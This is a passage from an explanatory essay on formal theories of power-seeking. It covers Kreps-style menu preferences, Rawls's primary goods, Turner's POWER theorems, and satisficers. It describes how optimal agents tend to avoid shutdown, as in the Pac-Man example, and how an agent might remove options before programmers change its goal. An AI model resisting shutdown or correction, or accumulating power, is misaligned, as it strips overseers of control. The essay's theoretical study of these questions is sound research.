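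The ranking also does not determine the agent's probabilities. If a mood for fish has a probability of one half and makes fish worth 6, it contributes as much as one that has a probability of one quarter and makes fish worth 12. The same ambiguity of scale affected the choice between the paperclip and staple machines. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtained sharper results by letting menus contain lotteries. It built on Kreps's later suggestion that the model could describe unforeseen contingencies, where a person wants flexibility but cannot list what she may need it for. She has no explicit prior over her future tastes, but if her choices are consistent enough, she acts as though she had one.

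### When finding out takes effort

Kreps's diner learns her mood for nothing. The economist Haluk Ergin, in a 2003 paper, and then Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, studied people who have to work out their own tastes. Their formula for the value of a menu is, in words,

value = the highest available figure for (expected score of the best item, given what thinking reveals) − (cost of that thinking).

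The diner chooses how hard to think, and her choice depends on the menu. In the middle column of the table, finding out her mood lowers her payoff by 1.5. With fish and steak on the menu, she thinks and gets 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, which is more than the 3 she would get by choosing blindly. With fish and an omelette, thinking would give her 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so she orders the omelette without thinking and gets 4.

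Costly thinking breaks Kreps's second condition. Adding fish to a menu with only an omelette doesn't change the menu's value, but adding it to a menu of steak and an omelette raises the value from 4 to 4.5. Thinking is worth the effort only when both specialised dishes are available. Ergin had proved that, for finite menus, costly thinking removes only this restriction. A ranking of menus satisfies preference for flexibility if and only if some model of costly contemplation could produce it.

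If thinking reduces the diner's payoff by c, the menu of all three dishes is worth 6 − c if she thinks and 4 if she does not. Adding fish and steak to the omelette is therefore worth 2 − c to her when c is below 2, and nothing otherwise. Ergin and Sarver prove a general result of this kind. If two people value single items alike, but thinking reduces the first person's payoff by less than the second's, then the first prefers a menu to a given single item whenever the second does, so flexibility is worth at least as much to the first.

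This counts against the simplest version of the argument from intractable goals, because a wide choice is worth less when it is harder to work out what one wants. The omelette, however, becomes more valuable. Adding it to a menu of fish and steak is worth nothing if the diner can learn her mood without any loss, 0.5 if finding out lowers her payoff by 2.5, and 1 if she can never find out. So an agent that cannot identify its goal should want things that are already fairly good for most of its possible goals. Money does not fit this description, because someone still has to decide what to buy with it.

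When thinking takes effort, an agent has a better reason to keep its options open if it will later learn which decision it faces. In Ergin and Sarver's example, a coin toss decides whether a diner goes to a seafood restaurant with tuna and salmon or to a steakhouse with filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait and choose after it. Ergin and Sarver expect her to prefer waiting, and call this preference aversion to contingent planning.

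Suppose that at each restaurant one dish is worth 6 to her and the other 0, and that working out which is which subtracts 1 from her total per restaurant. If she waits, she thinks about one restaurant and gets 6 − 1 = 5. If she plans ahead, she does best by thinking about both, which gives her 6 − 2 = 4. With ten equally likely restaurants, thinking about each one in advance would subtract 1 and add only 3/10 on average. If she planned ahead, she would therefore pick blindly and get 3 on average, while waiting would still give her 5.

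A bounded agent that may face any of ten problems can use the same reasoning. Solving all ten in advance would waste most of the effort, so it does better to hold means that would help with whichever one arises. This is probably the closest formal link between the effort that thinking takes and the value of options. It applies even when the agent knows its final goal.

Waiting is also worthwhile if thinking will become easier. Suppose that finding out what she wants would take a diner effort equivalent to 3 units of value today. She would order the omelette without finding out, and get 4. If the effort will fall to 1 next year, a menu that still offers all three dishes will be worth 5 to her then, so she would give up as much as 1 to postpone the choice. An agent that expects faster computers is in the same position.

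In both cases, the agent must be able to do the thinking when the time comes. Ergin and Sarver also describe a person who does not mind thinking but has limited time for it. If the diner has time to think about one restaurant but not two, she gets 6 by waiting for the coin and 4.5 by planning ahead. If she does not have time for even one, she gets 3 either way and has no reason to wait. An agent with a truly intractable goal is in a similar position to the diner in this last case.

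Ergin and Sarver discuss a further difficulty, which they call infinite regress. Choosing the best amount of thinking is itself a problem, usually harder than choosing dinner, and thinking about it takes effort too. They answer that the formula only describes a person whose choices satisfy their axioms, and that she need not solve it. This is a good defence of a theory of observed choices, but it helps less in predicting an unfamiliar agent, because nobody knows in advance whether its choices will satisfy the axioms. For example, the planning agent in the first section that wasted its first key certainly did not make the best use of its limited search.

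### Whether extra options can do harm

Kreps's first condition, that a larger menu is never worse, still holds under costly contemplation, because a person can always ignore the extra items and think as she would without them. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion when the costly information is about the world rather than about a person's own tastes. However, people often avoid options on purpose.

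Temptation is one reason a person may prefer a smaller menu. In a 2001 model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, each item has a considered value and a degree of temptation. The person chooses the item with the highest sum of the two, and the menu's value is that sum minus the temptation of the most tempting item on the menu. Suppose a salad has a considered value of 5 and no temptation, while a cake has a considered value of 2 and a temptation of 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5. If the cake is added, the person still orders the salad (5 against 4), but having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value to 3. If the cake's temptation were 4, the person would order it and the menu would be worth 2.

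A defender of the argument can reply that extra options tempt an agent only when what it wants now conflicts with what it will want when it chooses. Armstrong's agent endorses whatever it will discover about its goal, so extra options do not tempt it. The reply does not cover the agent that expects programmers to change its goal. Like a dieter who throws out the biscuits, that agent would have good reason to remove options it might use after the change.

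An agent may also prefer fewer options because choosing takes effort. *The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2008) describes a customer comparing three phone companies, which offer 3, 6 and 40 calling plans, with each larger set including the smaller ones. She prefers six plans to three because one of the extra plans may suit her better, but she prefers six to forty because choosing among forty is too much work. Ortoleva represents her preferences as the value of getting the best item from the menu, minus a term for the effort of thinking, which depends on the menu. This effort can include searching a long list and working out her own tastes.

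Ortoleva disagrees with Ergin and Sarver about whether the diner can decline to think. Suppose the effort of finding out her mood lowers the diner's payoff by 3. The menu of all three dishes is then worth 4 under Ergin and Sarver's formula, since she can order the omelette without working out her mood. If she feels bound to find the best dish, as in Ortoleva's formula, the menu is worth 6 − 3 = 3, and she would rather go somewhere that serves only omelettes. Ergin and Sarver explicitly assume that reading the menu takes no effort and that only working out how much one likes the items does. This assumption is doubtful for an agent that has to search to discover which plans it can choose from.

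Ortoleva reports an experiment by Salgado that tested whether people will give up options to avoid choosing from a long list. Subjects could choose one of 50 lotteries, or have a computer replace the list with five picked at random, which they could not see beforehand. Forty-eight per cent took the five, compared with 32 per cent when the original list had 25 lotteries. It made little difference whether subjects expected to learn afterwards which lottery had been best, so fear of regret does not seem to explain the result.

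A more famous experiment, by Iyengar and Lepper, compared tasting stalls in a Californian grocery. Of the customers who approached a stall with 24 jams, 3 per cent bought one, compared with 30 per cent at a stall with six. Later results have varied, and when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero. Large menus put some people off in some conditions, but the evidence does not support a general human dislike of them.

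Options can also hurt someone who expects to be judged with hindsight. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) takes the average gap between the result a person gets and the best result the menu could have given, multiplies it by K, and subtracts this from the menu's value. K measures how much the scrutiny bothers her. In the paper's example, a physician sees two types of patient equally often and has a test that points to the right type 60 per cent of the time. An established treatment is worth 10 for the first type and 1 for the second, a standard treatment is worth 5 and 6, and an experimental treatment is worth 14 and −2.5.

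With the first two treatments, she achieves 6 on average. With perfect hindsight she would have achieved 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. Adding the experimental treatment raises her average to 6.5, but it raises what she would have achieved with perfect hindsight to 10, so the menu is then worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is more than 1/3, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available, even though it would help her patients.

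Scrutiny is especially harmful to a person who must choose before learning the truth. Suppose the diner discovers her mood only after she has eaten. If the restaurant served only omelettes, she gets 4 and has nothing to regret. If it also offered fish and steak, she still orders the omelette, but one of the other dishes would have given her 6, so the menu is worth 4 − 2K. Adding the omelette to a menu of fish and steak does no harm, because it is not the best dish in either mood and so does not raise the standard. Cheung and Wang's central axiom is that an extra option does no harm if, in every situation, the menu already contains something at least as good. For an agent that cares only about results, K is zero, so extra options never make a menu worse.

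### Rawls's primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or their conception of the good, meaning their idea of what makes a life worth living. He argued that they would still want primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because these are useful whatever a person's plan of life turns out to be. They would therefore judge rules by the share of primary goods each person could expect. In the theorem of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, the agent knows its goal and only an observer does not.

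Critics replied that primary goods do not serve every conception of the good equally. Thomas Nagel argued in his review *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that these goods suit individual life plans better than conceptions that need a particular kind of society, such as one in which everyone works together towards a shared ideal. Adina Schwartz made a related objection in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), using the example of a socialist who finds fulfilment in his work and believes that more than a modest amount of wealth would make his life worse.

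Rawls had partly anticipated this. He conceded that some people, for religious or other reasons, might not want a larger share once the veil was lifted, but said nobody would force them to accept it and greater liberty does not hurt anyone. It is therefore rational to ask for more while still ignorant. This is Kreps's first condition, and the reply works well for a person's own share. It is weaker for someone who wants a shared way of life, because giving away his own money does not give him a society where other people have declined theirs.

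In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls answered that people in a just society can form religious and other communities, so primary goods need not favour individualism. He also denied that a just society must give every conception of the good an equal chance of flourishing. He later redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, instead of what anyone would want whatever else they wanted. This made them easier to defend as a standard of justice, but it gave up much of the claim about any rational agent, which is the claim that matters here.

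Rawls also thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities, and should choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is best. Armstrong's agent could use the same rule if the commenter is right that it has no proper prior. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its goal concerns paperclips or staples. Energy that can make or melt ten of either guarantees it a gain of 10, whereas each specialised machine may gain it nothing. The agent therefore prefers the energy without assigning probabilities, but it has no way to choose between the machines.

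The objection to Rawls is weaker for an agent acting alone, because it does not have to worry about how other people will use their shares and can leave its own energy unused. But gathering a resource can still destroy something the agent would have wanted, as covering the meadow with solar panels might.

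## Turner's theorem: most goals favour keeping options open

Armstrong's agent saves energy because it hasn't learned its goal yet. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, studied agents that know their goal and can work out the best way to achieve it. Here, the person trying to predict the agents' behaviour doesn't know the goal. Turner published his first results in December 2019, and he and his colleagues presented a heavily revised version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

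In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said the work grew out of a puzzle. He had been penalising agents for changing their ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. One agent took a longer route instead of pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck, although nobody had told it to be careful with boxes. Turner wanted to know why random goals were related to side effects that people care about.

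### Rewards and patience

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Actions can have random results, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The agent can always see which state it is in. The full list of rewards is called the reward function, and it represents the agent's goal.

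The agent adds up its rewards over an endless future, but it multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter as much. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient, and in the limit only its long-run average reward matters. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total from every state.

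The fork in the first section becomes an MDP if each of its six states has a reward: the fork itself, the end-state on the left, the junction on the right, and the three end-states beyond the junction. An agent that reaches an end-state stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. Suppose the rewards are independent and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

Let L be the reward of the left end-state, J the reward of the junction, and M the best of the three rewards beyond it. Going right is optimal when

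(1 − γ)J + γM ≥ L.

L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that right is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent with no patience compares only the two neighbouring states, so it moves right for half of reward functions. A very patient agent moves right for about 3/4 of them.

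This also explains why the value and the probability of going right were both 3/4 in the first section. They are equal because the rewards are evenly distributed. If the rewards were drawn independently from another continuous distribution, a very patient agent would still go right with a probability of about 3/4, but the average value of the best end-state on the right would generally not be 3/4.

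### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues built their measure of power from V*(s, γ), the optimal value of state s, which is the total discounted reward an agent gets if it starts there and acts optimally. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of s itself and E is an average over reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a total, which can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an amount per step.

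An end-state with reward r has an optimal value of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the end-state on the left has a POWER of 1/2. The same calculation gives the junction a POWER of 3/4. For a very patient agent, the fork has a POWER of 4/5, which is the average of the best of four rewards.

Both moves at the fork therefore reduce the agent's power, left by 3/10 and right by 1/20, so Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparison. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The agent that goes right then gives up the rest of its extra power by settling in an end-state. It kept its options open to use one of them, unlike the empowerment-maximising agents, which have no use for theirs.

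POWER can also differ between two states that have the same empowerment. Suppose an agent enters a building, walks through one of two rooms, and then settles in one of two gardens. In the first building each room leads to its own garden, and in the second each room leads to both. In either building the agent can reach two places in one step and two in two steps, so its empowerment at the entrance is one bit at both horizons. But only in the second building can it choose the best room and the best garden independently. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1/2, the entrance has a POWER of about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a similar pair of environments.

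### What "most" means

The calculations so far assume that every state is equally likely to have a high reward. If we assumed instead that only the left end-state ever has any reward, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on such assumptions, so they counted rearrangements.

Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a list of reward functions. In Turner's sense, right beats left for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many strictly favour right as strictly favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function, in which case the whole probability distribution is rearranged.

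For example, suppose the four end-states at the fork have rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent is very patient. The 9 is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible orders and on the left in 6, so going right is best in 18 and going left in 6. The same is true of any four different numbers. If one end-state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, there are only four arrangements, and going right is best in three of them.

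The proof swaps the reward of the left end-state with that of one end-state on the right and leaves all other rewards unchanged. Any arrangement of rewards that made left strictly better now makes right strictly better, and no two arrangements turn into the same one, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. A single swap proves no more than that. The fork allows three different swaps, which is why the arrangements favouring right outnumber those favouring left by three to one. The 2021 paper leaves open whether having more swaps strengthens the tendency in general, but Turner told AXRP that he had since proved numerical bounds.

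The theorem is about how many reward functions favour each action, and it holds even if everyone knows the agent's goal. To predict the agent's behaviour from it, an observer who does not know the goal has to treat the rearrangements as roughly equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

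### The two main theorems

One theorem holds at every discount rate but has a demanding condition. A policy's visit distribution records how often the agent visits each state under that policy, with later visits discounted. Suppose the agent can take action A or B, and some set of swaps between states turns every visit distribution available after B into one available after A. The options after A then contain a copy of the options after B. Turner and colleagues prove two things about such cases.

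1. A leads to at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions, provided that the agent cannot return to its starting state after B.
2. A is optimal for at least as many reward functions as B, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond A and B only by taking one of those actions or an equivalent one.

On AXRP, Turner gives the example of someone who needs to go shopping and can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. For anything she could do after ending the friendship, she could do something equivalent after asking for a lift, and she might also get the lift. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates this theorem for philosophers, then argues that it does not show AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

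The fork does not meet the condition. An agent that goes left reaches its final state immediately, while one that goes right must first spend a step at the junction, so relabelling the states cannot make the two match. In the earlier calculation, going right was optimal for more than half of reward functions at every positive discount rate, but that calculation assumed that rewards were independent and evenly distributed.

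The other theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward in the long run, so rewards collected on the way to a final state make no difference. It compares recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. If one set of these distributions contains a copy of a smaller set, and neither shares any states with the agent's other worthwhile outcomes, then optimal policies end up in the larger set for at least as many reward functions as in the smaller. The fork does meet this condition, with the three end-states on the right as the larger set and the left end-state as the smaller.

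### Pac-Man and the off switch

The second theorem implies that if an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for most reward functions it will not end up in any given one of them. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room, for instance, will usually not stay at the exact centre forever, though it may pass through the centre on its way somewhere else. But if the model represents shutdown as a state with no way out, the agent cannot pass through it, so an agent that would do better to end up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

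Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but dropping its score and letting any state have any reward. A ghost on the player's left is about to catch them, which would end the game on a screen showing the final position. Turning right keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available, and for most reward functions one of those outcomes is best. So most agents avoid the ghost, even though few of their goals resemble the real score. If there were 1,000 end-states with independent rewards from the same distribution, the screen reached by dying immediately would be the best of them for only one reward function in a thousand.

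The result depends on how the modeller defines the states. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same blank screen. Turner agreed that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. He suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future only slightly.

Randomness can also stop the theorem from applying. A reader named Ofer pointed out that if even one ghost moves at random, a player who stays alive cannot be sure of reaching any particular final screen. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires the outcomes after survival to include an exact copy of the outcome after death, which is certain. Turner and colleagues mention that irregular randomness can make this condition hard to meet. Turner suspected that a near-match would give a slightly weaker version of the same conclusion. This is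 plausible, but he hadn't proved it.

### Knowing and not knowing at the fork

The table compares three patient agents at the fork, using evenly distributed rewards.

| What the agent knows | What it does | What it would give up for its choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four values, from the start | Goes right for three goals in four, and left for the fourth | 2/5 on average to go right, or 1/5 on average to go left |
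| Nothing at the fork, but all the values at the junction | Always goes right | Up to 1/4 |
| Nothing, ever | Has no preference | Nothing |

The theorem covers only the top row. Most agents in that row go right, but each is heading for a particular end-state, so removing the two options on the right that it doesn't want would not change its behaviour. The agent in the middle row would care about losing those options, since it doesn't yet know which one it will want.

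An agent that can never judge outcomes belongs in the bottom row, so the theorem does not show that an agent with an intractable goal would seek power.

### College or trade school

Turner first thought he had proved something stronger, that optimal agents generally head for states with more power. Rohin Shah, who later became a co-author, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his theorems. Turner corrected the mistake in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Shah suggested its example of the student choosing between college and trade school.

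In that example, college leads to two careers, and trade school leads to a third while keeping the other two open. If only careers give reward, a patient student with evenly distributed rewards has a POWER of 3/4 at trade school and 2/3 at college. Yet going straight to college is best for two students in three.

POWER is an average of how well agents do, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often that action is the best one. Keeping the third career open helps only a minority of students, so it raises the average without changing what most students do.

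On AXRP, Turner gives the example of a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. The person could gain power by spending a moment upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place. However, almost everyone wants to be somewhere they can already go, so they leave at once.

The college case does not meet the conditions of the theorem about long-run outcomes, because its two sets of outcomes overlap. A student who goes to trade school can still enter either of the college careers. At the fork, the outcomes do not overlap, because going either way rules out everything on the other side.

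A student who does not yet know what she wants should often choose differently. Suppose she will find out how much she likes each career while she is at her first school, whichever that is. If she starts at college, she can expect the better of two careers, worth 2/3. If she starts at trade school, she can take the third career or go on to college, which delays the other two by one course. If each course of delay multiplies the value of a career by γ, starting at trade school is worth

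1/2 + γ²/4.

This is more than 2/3 whenever γ is above about 0.82. So if delaying a career by one course reduces its value by less than about 18 per cent, every such student should go to trade school first. If the same students had known their preferences from the beginning, two thirds of them would have gone straight to college. In this case, the agent's uncertainty supports power-seeking, but the observer's does not.

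### Agents that cannot find the optimal policy

In the discussion of his correction, Turner distinguished two kinds of farsightedness. One is how much an agent cares about distant rewards, which the discount rate measures, and the other is how many steps ahead it can compute. His theorems vary the first and assume the second is unlimited. Turner thinks gaining power is a good heuristic for agents that see only a few steps ahead, such as Shannon's chess program, but he said this informally, and the theorems neither prove nor contradict it.

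Kosoy compared the world to a network of points and paths, which would give such agents a further reason to keep their options open. She proposed studying random networks, and conjectured that small changes would rarely cut a well-connected point off from most of the places it could reach. Suppose each route on an agent's map independently has a 10 per cent chance of being blocked. An agent relying on one route fails 10 per cent of the time, but if it first moves safely to a point with three separate routes to the same destination, it fails only 0.1 per cent of the time.

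The routes have to be separate, though. An island with one bridge to a large city has access to thousands of destinations, but loses all of them if the bridge closes. Kosoy suggested that such bottlenecks would be uncommon in a reasonable distribution of networks, but she left open which distributions are reasonable. If she is right, an agent that distrusts its map has reason to prefer well-connected positions even when it knows exactly where it wants to go.

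An appendix to the 2021 paper shows that limited computation can also change which states are powerful. Turner and colleagues note that in theory everyone has a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. They propose measuring power using the policies an agent would actually find for each reward function, instead of the optimal ones.

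Their example has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end-state and half to another. On the right there are three end-states. One action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the rest to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon know how to reach both end-states on the left and the third on the right, but it will practically never find the other two.

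With evenly distributed rewards and a patient agent, the revised measure gives these values.

| What the agent can do | Power at the start | Power on the left | Power on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reach every end-state except the two hidden ones | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Reach every end-state | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent with unlimited computation gains power by going right, but the agent that has learned only the easy routes gains it by going left. Someone who applied the theorem to the second agent would wrongly predict that it would find going right more useful.

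The top row also describes some agents with intractable goals. Such an agent might know how to reach all five end-states but be unable to tell which is best. It would then behave the same way whatever its reward function, so if rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, it has the same power in every state under the revised measure. It gains nothing by moving to a state with more options, like the agent at the fork that can never judge the end-states.

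Turner said on AXRP that an agent will seek power only if a plan for gaining it is "cognitively accessible" to the agent. An agent that knows how to bring about some outcomes but not how to gain power won't seek power, however useful it would be.

### Resources, and worlds made of parts

Ofer's broader objection was that the paper shows very little about resources. An early version included a theorem that supposedly showed farsighted agents would usually acquire them. The published version has only a conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Ofer argued that self-preservation is the only widely useful aim the paper really addresses, so nobody should cite it as a formal proof of instrumental convergence in general.

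Turner disagreed with most of Ofer's criticisms but accepted this last suggestion, though he added that the paper already stated its limits clearly enough. Another reader, Adam Shimi, replied that the paper claims to treat only a special case of instrumental convergence. Both replies are fair to the paper, but neither answers the objection about resources. An MDP contains no energy or money unless the modeller puts them in. To show that an agent would accumulate money, one would have to show that states where it has more money offer a larger set of outcomes and that the symmetry conditions hold.

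Ofer also gave an example in which staying powerful is usually the wrong choice. A car is on a one-way street with five parking places, and the last place stands for shutdown. At each place the car can park for good or drive on. For a very patient agent with evenly distributed rewards, POWER falls from 5/6 at the first place to 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and finally 1/2. Staying at the first place keeps the most power, but it is optimal for only one reward function in five.

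Turner replied that the theorem about long-run outcomes correctly predicts that most agents here will stop somewhere before the last place, as four in five do. Both of them were right, since most of these agents give up power at the first opportunity and most also avoid shutdown. The theorem predicts where agents end up, and an agent can avoid one bad end-state without trying to stay as powerful as possible.

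John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought POWER was basically the right notion but objected to the kind of model behind it. In an MDP like Turner's, each state describes the whole world and isn't divided into parts, so the model can't represent that two states differ only in the colour of a door, or that one object is far from another. Wentworth wanted a model with separate variables, and gave the example of a strategy computer game in which players can build, move or destroy almost anything given enough time. The details of today's map hardly matter in the long run, but the players' stocks of a few resources do. So anyone who wants to control something far away or far in the future has to compete for those same few resources.

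Turner agreed and described his theory as a starting point that needed this kind of addition. He still saw an advantage in a definition of power that doesn't depend on how anyone divides the world into parts.

The lack of parts also affects what "most goals" means. A goal of having many paperclips gives the same reward to all states with the same number of paperclips. Rearranging the rewards among whole states destroys this pattern, so nine paperclips might be excellent if the door is red and worthless if it is blue. In all but the smallest models, nearly all the goals the theorem counts are patternless ones that nobody would deliberately give to an agent. Turner has argued informally that simple goals favour power even more strongly, because they often let an agent earn reward repeatedly, which gives it a reason to protect itself. That may well be true, but it does not follow from counting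 rearrangements.

### Turner's later doubts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to studying optimal policies at all. He argued that in any environment like the real world, the optimal policy is absurdly complicated and would take infinite computing power to find. Following it would be more like using a cheat sheet than having a skill. Ngo said he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but could still make useful predictions about AlphaStar, a program that plays it well. For example, he could predict that AlphaStar would not take over the world.

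Turner defended the focus on optimal policies as a simplification like those physicists use, and as a first step towards a theory of realistic agents. He also argued that the main lesson does not depend on perfect computation, because people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off, so a clever agent could see it too.

This reply assumes that an agent can easily recognise survival as useful, which is premise 2 of the argument from intractable goals and not part of the theorem. The agents in the theorem already have the best plan, so they do not have to recognise anything as generally useful. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring him had made the work much less useful.

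Turner said in the AXRP interview that the paper alone should not greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. By 2023 he was warning readers that the theorems were correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. His main reason was that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. When developers train a neural network with rewards, the rewards control how strongly each experience changes it. The trained network need not have reward as its goal, so a theorem about policies that maximise reward may not describe it.

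He also came to distrust predictions about training that are based on counting possible outcomes. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems, out of 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers give wrong answers to the other problems, yet trained networks learn to add correctly. This shows that training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data, so it may not be equally likely to produce every goal.

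Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans by scoring possible outcomes with its own utility function. By the time of his warning, he and Prasad Tadepalli had also extended them beyond optimal policies to retargetable procedures, meaning that changing the procedures' goal parameters can redirect their choices to other outcomes.

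## Agents that do not optimise: satisficers and trained systems

Turner's 2021 theorems describe agents that follow the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that many other decision procedures also tend to seek power, provided that changing a procedure's goal can redirect its choices.

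### Counting by rearrangement

The basic example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible endings: the player dies to a nearby ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. A decision procedure takes a parameter, here a utility for each ending, and returns the probability of choosing each ending. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some rearrangement of the utilities makes it favour survival whenever it favoured death before.

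For an agent that maximises utility, the rearrangements are swaps like those at the fork. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent survive. Survival is therefore best in four of the six arrangements, and death in two.

The general theorem works the same way. Suppose that n different rearrangements each turn any parameter favouring one set of outcomes, A, into a parameter favouring another set, B. The new parameters must all be different, and the agent must be able to have them. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given parameter, at least n times as many favour B as favour A, a bound the 2021 theorems did not give. For example, if B contains 500 copies of A, B is optimal for at least 500 times as many goals as A is.

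The copies matter because having more options is not enough. Suppose going left leads to one outcome for certain, while going right offers a choice of two gambles over two other outcomes. One gamble has chances of 70 and 30 per cent, and the other reverses them. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, going left is best in four of the six possible orders. In those four, the left outcome has a utility of 10 or 9, and neither gamble has an expected utility above 7.

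### A satisficer at the fork

A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it picks at random among the outcomes whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and Pac-Man's three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be arranged in six ways. Two endings are then always acceptable. If death has utility 0, the agent always survives. Otherwise it survives half the time. Two of the six arrangements favour survival, four are ties and none favours death. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival, but by their own figures it is one third. The theorem still holds, because it ignores ties.

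Suppose the four end-states of the fork from the first section, one on the left and three on the right, have rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 in some order. The table gives counts across the 24 possible orders for two kinds of satisficer. One picks at random among the acceptable end-states. The other looks left first, stops if the end-state there is good enough, and otherwise goes right.

| Threshold | Acceptable end-states | Random pick: orders favouring right / tied / favouring left | Left checked first: orders in which it goes right |
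|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 18 / 0 / 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 / 12 / 0 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 24 / 0 / 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the 24 orders, the satisficer that picks at random goes right with probability 3/4 at every threshold, just as a patient maximiser does. To do this, it must have a list of all the end-states, know which are acceptable and know how to reach each one. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that moved at random would go right half the time.

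The satisficer that checks left first avoids most of this work. The theorem does not cover it, because its choice depends on where the end-states are as well as on their rewards. The lower the reward it will accept, the more often it gives up the larger set of options. This may be the more realistic kind of satisficing for an agent with limited computation.

### Which procedures qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, given the right copies. Such procedures include noisy choice, where better outcomes are exponentially more likely; taking the best of a few randomly drawn outcomes; choosing at random from the top tenth; and always picking the worst outcome.

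The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, since no change to its utilities makes it survive. An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random also ignores its utilities, but the theorem still applies because the agent survives two times in three. The parameter need not represent a goal. In another example, it is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies only if the number is 1.

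These cases show that the theorem has little to do with an agent's reasons. The extra options on the right are worth nothing to an agent that can never judge the end-states at the fork, so it would not give up anything to go right. But if it picks an end-state at random and heads there, it still goes right three times in four, so its behaviour fits the theorem.

### A learning agent in Montezuma's Revenge

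Turner and Tadepalli's case study is about *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. Its rare rewards make it hard for learning programs. The case study is a mathematical argument about such programs rather than an experiment.

Predictions about which action a program will favour depend on what its designers reward. Suppose a player's first action in a game can be to climb down a ladder or to do one of four other things. The program playing the game tries actions, remembers their rewards and usually repeats the best one. If the designers reward first actions, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards favour one of the other actions as favour the ladder. If they reward later outcomes instead, and every other action is fatal, most arrangements favour the ladder because it leads to more outcomes.

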